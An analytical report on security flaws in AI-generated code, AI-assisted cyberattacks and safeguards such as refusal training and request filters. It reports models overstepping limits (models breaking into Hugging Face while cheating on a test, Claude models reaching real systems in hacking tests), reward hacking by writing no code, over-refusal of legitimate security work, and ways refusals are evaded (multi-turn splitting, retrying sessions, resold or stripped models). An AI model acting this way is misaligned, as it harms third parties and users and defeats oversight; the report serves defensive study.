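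Since May 2025, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* has listed published vulnerabilities that AI-generated code introduced. The name comes from "vibe coding", or having AI write software without reading it closely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives 6 new cases for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March. The March figure seems to cover only the first 20 days, because it is included in a total of 74 that The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* dates to 20 March. By 24 March the project's page listed 78 cases, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

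Suppose the parcel shop discovers the injection flaw in its order form, publishes a security advisory and replaces the joined query with the parameterised one. According to its method page, Vibe Security Radar starts from the advisory and finds the commit (a saved set of changes) that fixed the flaw. It then runs `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find where the joined query came from. If that earlier commit carries an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address, a language model checks whether the commit introduced the flaw.

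Each step can go wrong. If somebody re-indented the line with the query, `git blame` may point to that person's commit. A missing check is harder to trace, because the repair may only add lines, leaving no faulty line to look up. A signature shows only that a tool took part in the commit, and a developer could have written the query by hand and asked an agent to build the page around it. The project warns that its language model may misjudge borderline cases, but gives no error rate for this step.

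### Why the count is too low

A flaw reaches the list only if somebody discovers it, an advisory and a public fix follow, and the original commit still carries a signature. Roughly,

expected count = F × d × p × s

where F is the number of flaws that AI tools have put into public code, d is the share that anyone has discovered, p is the share of those with an advisory and a traceable fix, and s is the share of those with a surviving signature. With invented values of 10,000 flaws, 10%, 25% and 30%, the list would have 75 entries. The actual 78 are therefore compatible with the high flaw rates in benchmarks, and with much lower ones too.

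Missing signatures may be the largest gap in the Radar's count. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 300 advisories, and its developers seem to have relied heavily on AI, but they had removed most traces of the tools, so the Georgia Tech team could confirm only about 20 cases. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Radar, told Infosecurity Magazine that the real total across open-source software is probably five to ten times what the Radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. He extrapolated from projects like OpenClaw, and other projects may remove signatures much more or less often.

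Signatures also distort comparisons between tools. Claude Code appears most often on the list, mostly because it always signs commits, according to Zhao. Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. A company that chose the tool with the fewest entries might just be choosing the one that is hardest to detect.

The 78 cases are about 0.2% of the 46,831 advisories that the Radar scanned, or about 0.7% of the advisories that had a fix to trace, which were only 24% of the total. Neither percentage measures how much of the problem AI causes. Zhao described the count to The Register as a lower bound and not a ratio, since failing to detect AI in the other cases doesn't mean that people wrote the code. Comparing the percentages with AI's share of new code could also mislead, because many advisories concern code that is older than these tools, and a lot of new public code is in projects that nobody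 audits. Such a comparison could make Claude Code's output look safer than average, since by Zhao's figures it alone had recently made over 4% of public commits on GitHub in one month.

### Why a rising count can mislead

The Radar's monthly count rose almost sixfold between January and March. Growing use of AI tools probably explains part of this, but the count would also rise if people discovered more flaws. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,492 advisories that GitHub had reviewed and published in 2026 up to 23 September, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 in each of the previous three years.

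*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that AI is speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in July, five times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Any later rise in AI-linked flaws therefore has to be compared with the rise in all published flaws.

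One project can also shift a count this small. OpenClaw accounted for about 20 of the first 74 cases and five of the ten most recent entries on the Radar's page in late March.

Some published vulnerabilities don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 CVE entries from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented entries had still reached the US government's official database. The Radar probably excludes most such entries, because an invented flaw has no real fix to trace, but a simple count of CVE numbers would include them.

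The descriptions of individual flaws are useful even though the totals are uncertain. Three of those ten recent entries let an attacker bypass a check on identity or permissions. For example, one OpenClaw feature identified users by a display name that they could change. Only one of the ten, a cross-site scripting flaw, clearly belongs to the four types in Veracode's test. Ten entries are a tiny sample, but they suggest that testing only those four types would miss much of what goes wrong in deployed software.

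### Repairs, writing style and real coding sessions

Segal and colleagues looked for signs of AI tools in the commits that advisories cite, which are mostly fixes. They linked 469 of 35,774 reviewed advisories to evidence of a coding agent. The agent was credited directly in 448 of these, and the only evidence in the other 21 was instruction or configuration files in the repository. The count excludes 29 advisories in which a human contributor shared a name with a tool.

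In most of the 469 cases, AI probably helped fix the flaw rather than caused it. About 53% of the 469 were of high or critical severity. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports 14 critical and 25 high-severity cases among the Radar's first 74, which is also 53%. On this rough comparison, the flaws that AI tools introduce aren't more severe than the ones they help fix.

In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a classifier that recognises AI-written code by its style and so doesn't need signatures. They applied it to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. They found that AI-written code was concentrated in tests, documentation and routine code, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical settings. Some CWE types were over-represented in the code attributed to AI, and nearly identical insecure passages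 appeared in unrelated projects. This fits Zhao's concern that developers who use the same models will get the same bugs, so an attacker who finds one can search for it in other projects.

The classifier's labels are somewhat uncertain. The researchers took their human examples from 2008 to 2010, to ensure that no language model had written them, and generated the AI examples with recent models. A classifier could do well on this set by telling old code from new. The types of code also differed, with web and application code making up 56% of the AI examples and 26% of the human ones. Good results on this set therefore wouldn't show that the classifier can tell a person's code from a model's when both were written in 2025.

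*SWE-chat* (2026) studies recorded sessions in which real developers used coding agents. For each commit, the researchers ran Semgrep on the project before and after and counted the new alerts. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 new alerts per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits that a person and an agent wrote together and 0.12 for those written by people alone. All three kinds of commits introduced more alerts than they removed.

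This comes closest to a field comparison between AI and human code, though it counts alerts, not confirmed vulnerabilities. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, nearly half of the programs Semgrep flagged were false positives. If Semgrep is equally unreliable on AI and human code, the ratio of almost four to one would hold. However, the ratio may partly reflect different tasks, since developers might leave web pages to an agent and write small corrections themselves, and web pages give a scanner more to flag. The rate of one alert per 2,100 lines is also far below the rates in benchmarks, but the same model could produce that rate and still write flaws into half of all risky functions.

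*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) collects real applications and has several AI agents audit their code. This can find unreported flaws, but the results depend on how reliable the agents are.

### Attacks with cheap models

Evidence of malicious use comes mainly from government agencies and from companies that investigate attacks. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

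*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) describes software that lets a language model carry out many steps of an attack. Its makers intended it for authorised security testing. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models. The effects on victims ranged from outages to compromised systems.

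The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC also said the tools gave the agents no capability beyond what a typical attacker already had (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks were easy to detect because they generated so much activity, though the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

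Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, described a case in which an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, with very little guidance. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection vulnerability, the same type of flaw as in the parcel shop's form. The agent did most of the technical work for this step. Johnson doesn't say whether it refused at first, or what the attacker did once inside. There is no sign that AI had written the vulnerable software.

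A second case involved no malicious request for the models to refuse. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported in late July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into real systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The models combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the attack.

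The NCSC's findings and the Hugging Face case may differ partly because of timing and access. Attackers were using cheap models, while OpenAI was testing some of its strongest. On 1 December the NCSC followed its account with a warning about "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. The familiar methods used in attacks up to November are therefore a poor guide to what attackers will do once models that strong become cheap.

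### When no disguised request is needed

Loui said CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Even older open models such as DeepSeek's can be effective with the right software around them. Their safeguards are "easy to overcome", and a user whose request fails can try again in a new session.

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model, with no provider to filter requests or ban accounts. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open models are approaching the cyber capabilities of the leading closed ones, and that underground markets sell models with their safeguards already bypassed.

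An attacker who buys resold access to a commercial model may still face the model's refusals and the provider's filters. The attacker mainly gains anonymity, since the provider sees the account holder and not the person behind the request. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes attackers who targeted databases containing customers' keys to language-model services, which is one way a reseller could obtain access.

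The danger implied by a model's refusal rate depends on which other models an attacker can use. An attacker who can choose among several models is limited by the highest value of cᵢqᵢ, where cᵢ is model i's compliance rate and qᵢ is the share of accepted requests that lead to working harmful code. Suppose a well-guarded model accepts 3% of requests and 90% of the resulting programs work, while an open model accepts 95% and only half work. The success rates are 2.7% and 47.5%, so halving the first model's compliance rate would hardly affect an attacker who can use the second.

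The closed model's safeguards would still matter against attackers whose task is too hard for an open model, or who lack the skill or hardware to run one. That group can shrink as open models catch up, even if the closed model's refusal rate stays the same.

### Which attacks become public

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Between them, the users had applied AI to all 14 stages in MITRE's catalogue of attackers' behaviour, from reconnaissance to damage. Anthropic selected accounts that it knew enough about to classify the users' actions. The sample shows how varied the misuse was, but not how common it was or how often it worked.

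A company also sees only the misuse of its own models. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that the most capable attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid being watched. A fall in detected misuse at one company could therefore mean that its safeguards work or that its most capable attackers have moved elsewhere.

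Investigators who start from the victim's side see the attack but rarely see whether a model was used. In one case, Sophos could prove AI use only because the attackers' development tools were still on a device it could examine. Sophos concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can show. Other analysts told Johnson, without giving a count, that attackers increasingly build new malware for each target, which makes it harder to link attacks through shared code.

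Published cases are also a poor guide to how often harmful code works. If attackers make 1,000 attempts and 50 succeed, but investigators publish ten of the successes and one of the failures, 91% of the published attempts will have succeeded, although the true rate was 5%. JAWS-Bench records failures, so its figure of 27 running harmful programs per 100 requests is based on a known number of requests, but the programs had no real target. The Argentine case had a real target, but the number of attempts it was drawn from is unknown, so combining it with the JAWS-Bench figure wouldn't produce a success rate for real attacks.

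## Which safeguards help, and what do they cost?

In the Argentine case, an AI agent broke in through an SQL injection flaw. A refusal might have stopped the agent, and a parameterised query would have blocked that route. Different people control these two safeguards, and neither can replace the other. The table shows where each safeguard applies and what it can do about the two kinds of unsafe code.

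| Where it acts | Insecure code | Malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Can make secure code more likely | Can teach refusal |
| Incoming request | Reminders can help, filters rarely do | Filters can block or reroute requests |
| Generated code | Scanning and repair can remove flaws | An output filter can withhold the answer |
| Agent's permissions | Limit the damage while the agent works | Limit the damage while the agent works |
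| Review before release | Can catch flaws | Can catch code planted in an honest project |

Scanning and review depend on somebody who wants the software to be safe. A person using a model to write malware will skip them.

### Training on malicious requests

In *MOCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) tested twenty models on malicious coding requests, including tasks spread over several turns of a conversation so that each step looks harmless. The requests cover 13 kinds of malware. There are two test sets of 200 requests each, one with requests of all kinds and one with only requests for logic bombs, malicious code that waits for a trigger, which the researchers kept out of the training data. An automated evaluator judged the responses without anyone running the code, and it counted any help, even a partial explanation, as a failure to refuse.

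Averaged over the two sets, the seven closed models refused between 13.0% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 54.5% (Amazon Nova Pro) of the requests. The 13 open models refused between 2.5% (StableCode-3B) and 49.0% (Qwen2.5-Coder-14B). Models refused much less often when a task was spread over several turns. The largest drops were 54.1 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 45.0 for GPT-4o, assuming the paper's percentages here are differences between rates, as they are elsewhere.

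An honest developer might send the same opening request as an attacker, so refusing it can block legitimate work. Zhou and colleagues want models to help until the conversation as a whole becomes clearly malicious.

They then trained nine open models on about 10,000 malicious prompts mixed with 10,000 ordinary coding tasks. The table gives percentages before and after this training. The outside benchmarks are RMCBench, MaliciousGPT, AdvBench and HarmBench. The coding score comes from two sets of programming problems with unit tests.

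| Model | Refused, MOCHA | Refused, outside benchmarks | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 8.3 → 30.0 | 59.4 → 63.3 | 50.0 → 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 14.3 → 31.0 | 66.6 → 77.0 | 60.0 → 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32.0 → 61.0 | 81.8 → 90.5 | 72.5 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34.5 → 53.5 | 83.9 → 88.8 | 76.0 → 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 49.0 → 79.8 | 88.2 → 95.3 | 80.1 → 79.3 |
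| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 3.8 → 35.0 | 43.4 → 71.3 | 57.1 → 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 15.8 → 41.3 | 65.5 → 83.5 | 69.3 → 68.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.8 → 45.8 | 55.1 → 83.6 | 47.4 → 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 → 51.0 | 52.4 → 81.0 | 55.6 → 58.9 |

The abstract reports "up to 32.4% increase in rejection rates" on outside benchmarks. This figure is meant to be the nine models' average gain, in percentage points, on MaliciousGPT, the benchmark with the largest improvement, but it seems to contain an arithmetic error. The nine gains add up to 226.7 points, which gives an average of 32.4 only when divided by seven instead of nine. Dividing by seven also reproduces the paper's averages for the other three benchmarks. The correct averages are 25.2 points for MaliciousGPT, 21.8 for RMCBench, 12.6 for HarmBench and 1.6 for AdvBench, where most models already refused everything. On MaliciousGPT,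 the average refusal rate rose from 58.5% to 83.7%, a relative increase of 43%.

Training reduced coding ability only slightly. Eight of the nine scores fell, but the average loss was less than one point. The coding problems don't resemble attacks, so a model that refused all security work could still solve them. The scores therefore don't measure how often the trained models refuse legitimate requests.

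### Training for both outcomes

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write secure code and refuse malicious requests. The model first learns security rules from worked examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that pass checks for security, correctness and helpfulness. The researchers found that models could earn the security reward by writing no code, so they gave the full reward only to secure code and 0.8 to refusals.

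They compared the method with SafeCoder and with ProSec, another training method for secure code, all on the same 14-billion-parameter model:

| | Untrained | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code (CodeLMSec) | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
| Secure and functional (CWEval, Python) | 48% | 20% | 56% | 52% |
| Safe answers to requests for attack help | 99.1% | 99.5% | 82.5% | 96.2% |
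| Benign cyber requests answered | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 97.9% |

SafeCoder's training made code look much more secure on CodeLMSec, but the model answered only about a quarter of benign cybersecurity requests, and less of its code was both secure and functional. ProSec improved the code and reduced false refusals, but it also made the model more willing to help with attacks.

PurpCode has the best balance of the three, though its gain is large on CodeLMSec and very small on CWEval. The CWEval rates are all multiples of 4%, which fits a set of 25 tasks, so the rise from 48% to 52% would be a single task.

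### Reminders in the prompt

A security reminder takes almost no effort to add, but general reminders helped little in Kabanov's tests. Asking for a threat model first, or stating specific requirements, seems more useful.

Reminders to refuse malicious requests have mixed results. Zhou and colleagues added an instruction to put safety first, reject prompts that appear malicious and otherwise be helpful. Across the nine models, the average refusal rate on MOCHA rose from 22.3% to 25.9%. One model's rate rose from 14.3% to 28.5%, but the rates of two others fell. Training raised the average to 47.6%.

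Reminders can also cause false refusals. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measured how often various defences led models to refuse safe prompts, mostly outside coding. For two defences that add instructions to the prompt, the rate of false refusals varied greatly between models and sets of prompts. A developer would therefore have to test a reminder on the model they plan to use.

### Filters on cyber requests

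Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that sent flagged cybersecurity requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. According to Anthropic, an outside partner tested the safeguards with harmful single-turn requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, and Fable 5 complied with none, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known bypass techniques.

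Days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access because of a US export control directive. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned with a new classifier, which in over 99% of cases blocks the bypass that prompted the directive. That figure covers one technique and doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the classifier blocks.

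Anthropic said it had tuned the original filters to be cautious. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and false alarms, and it covers requests about biology, chemistry and copying the model as well as cybersecurity. A security team would probably trigger the filters far more often than the average user.

The filters may have interfered with attempts to get secure code. In *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, a Ukrainian article relaying TechCrunch's reporting, Syzov (2026) quotes the security specialist Matt Suiche as saying that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the switch to Opus 4.8. Another researcher complained that Fable refused even to read a blog post. These anecdotes come from the first days after launch and don't establish how often such problems occurred. If Suiche's experience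 was typical, though, a developer who added a security reminder could have received code from a weaker model.

Developers can reduce false alarms after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. The cyber filters might not improve as much, because requests for exploits may be harder to tell apart from requests for defensive work than dangerous biology is from everyday health questions.

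### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of malicious requests but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests:

- 100 are malicious, and the filter flags 95 of them
- 99,900 are legitimate, and the filter flags 999 of them

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are correct, or about 9%. In general, if m is the share of requests that are malicious, c the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of legitimate requests that it flags,

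share of alarms that are correct = mc / (mc + (1 − m)f)

Raising the catch rate, c, to 99% hardly changes the share of alarms that are correct, which stays at about 9%. To make half the alarms correct, the developer would have to reduce the false alarm rate, f, from 1% to about 0.1%.

The filter in this example is still useful because it reduces the number of malicious requests that get through from 100 to 5. Whether that justifies 999 false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. Banning the user each time would be indefensible, but answering with a slightly weaker model would inconvenience users much less.

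False alarms also add up over a session. If each legitimate request had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, about 18% of 20-request sessions (1 − 0.99²⁰) would have at least one false alarm. Keeping that share below 5% would require a false-alarm rate per request below about 0.26%. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in sessions about security, so fewer sessions are affected, but the people in those sessions get more of them.

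### Legitimate work that models refuse

Safeguards can make models refuse legitimate requests. In cybersecurity, the usual measure of this problem is the false refusal rate, which Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta (2024) define in *CyberSecEval 2* as the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it misclassifies them as unsafe. They wrote prompts that sound suspicious but have a legitimate purpose, many of them about cyber defence. Several models refused fewer than 15% of these prompts, while CodeLlama-70B refused 70%.

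Liu and colleagues ran newer models on the 750 prompts in this set. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 96.1% appropriately, o4-mini 92.5% and Qwen3-32B 77.5%. The failures include irrelevant and unsafe answers as well as refusals. They also replaced the original pattern-matching detector with an LLM judge, so for both reasons the results aren't directly comparable with those from 2024.

Real requests may be harder than these. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 conversations from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2%. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. Models refused 43.8% of requests to make a system harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but none of those about reading logs.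 These refusal rates include vague or deflecting answers, and all three models date from 2024.

Requests that contained words such as "exploit" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. The paper describes the two groups as semantically equivalent, but they consist of different requests sorted by keyword, so differences in the tasks may explain part of the gap.

Students were refused more often when they said they were authorised to do the work (21.8% compared with 11.6%). When the researchers removed that statement from the refused requests, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The overall rates imply that only about 130 requests contained such a statement, so the drop represents roughly ten refusals, and some of those might have disappeared if the original wording had been tried again. Still, saying "I am authorised" clearly did not reliably help. A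 model can't verify the claim, which is a good reason to check identities outside the conversation, as Anthropic's programme for security professionals does.

### Scanning and repairing the code

A scanner can check a program written by a model for flaws and return its alerts to the model for repair. The results so far are mixed. Scanner alerts helped DeepSeek on one of Lunghi and colleagues' benchmarks but hurt it on another, and PromSec broke much of the code it was meant to repair.

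Whether the method helps depends on how many flaws it repairs and how many sound programs it breaks. Among working programs, let v be the share with a flaw, r the scanner's recall and g the share of detected flaws that the model repairs without breaking the program. Let f be the share of sound programs that the scanner wrongly flags and b the share of those that the model then breaks. The change in the secure-and-functional share is

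vrg − (1 − v)fb

In the human-labelled Python sample, 39% of the programs were vulnerable. Semgrep detected 54% of these and wrongly flagged about 32% of the secure programs. If the model repaired 60% of the correctly flagged programs and broke 30% of the wrongly flagged ones, about 13% of all programs would become secure and about 6% would stop working. That would be a net gain of 7 percentage points, but 26% of the programs would still be vulnerable. If the model broke 65% of the wrongly flagged programs, there would be no net gain.

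The repair loop also stops when the scanner reports no flaws, even if it has missed one. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) shows a program written with SVEN that loads a visitor's data in a way that lets the visitor run commands. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged it but CodeQL did not, so a loop that relied on CodeQL would have accepted it. Unit tests after each repair would catch some of the broken programs, and a second scanner would catch some missed flaws but raise more false alarms.

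### Permissions and review

Restricting an agent's permissions limits which files, accounts and networks it can reach if it follows planted instructions or runs something harmful, but it doesn't make the agent's code any better. It also prevents some legitimate work, since an agent without internet access can't download the packages that many programs need.

Such limits must be enforced by the system, not just stated in the prompt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the filters on Anthropic's released products, so a working network restriction would have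 been the main protection for the outside systems.

A review before release can find flaws that a scanner has no rule for, such as the missing ownership check in the parcel shop's code. An AI security review helped in Kabanov's tests but used much more computing. Human review takes staff time and isn't fully reliable, as the two engineers in Lunghi and colleagues' study sometimes disagreed.

### Changed wording and fixed tests

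Tessa and colleagues argue that most tests of secure code generation use clear, cooperative prompts, while real developers write vague ones and attackers choose theirs to cause trouble. They call security "a worst-case property", meaning that a good average over cooperative prompts is not enough. If a model writes secure code for 90% of tasks under each of ten wordings, and the failures are independent, it will be secure under all ten for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of tasks. Real failures overlap, so the true share would be between 35% and 90%, and a test with one wording can't show where in that range it falls.

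The argument for testing worst-case wordings is strongest when an attacker can influence the prompt, such as through a feature request on a public project page. An honest developer usually sends one wording without searching for the worst one, so the average over realistic wordings better describes that developer's risk. A useful test would report both the worst-case and average results.

The number of turns matters as well as the wording of the prompt. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* tested 30 models on legitimate tasks and found 15–20% fewer correct and secure programs when a task took several turns. Software that lets a model work as an agent improved correctness but sometimes reduced security.

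The main objection to a fixed set of reworded prompts is that developers will soon train for it. Tessa and colleagues warn that public benchmarks may overlap with training data, yet they want all methods to use a common benchmark, which would give developers a single target. Liu and colleagues used the scanner CodeGuru both to reward PurpCode during training and in some of its security tests, so part of the improvement on those tests could be specific to that scanner.

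In MOCHA, average refusal after training rose by 27.7 points on the mixed test set and by 22.9 points on logic bombs, a category held out of training. This is good evidence that the models did not simply memorise requests. It is only a partial test, though, because the same language model wrote the prompts in both sets using the same kinds of disguise, so the logic-bomb prompts were new only in subject.

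New attacks written by people are harder to train against. In a competition run by Amazon, university teams tried to make models produce unsafe answers, and Liu and colleagues replayed 1,000 of the conversations that targeted a smaller PurpCode model. PurpCode-32B's code was secure in 77.6% of the relevant cases, compared with 57.3% for the next-best model, Claude Sonnet 4. On a separate test of malicious requests spread over several turns, PurpCode gave safe answers in 87.8% of cases and Sonnet 4 in 95.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that PurpCode did worse because its reinforcement learning used only single-turn requests.
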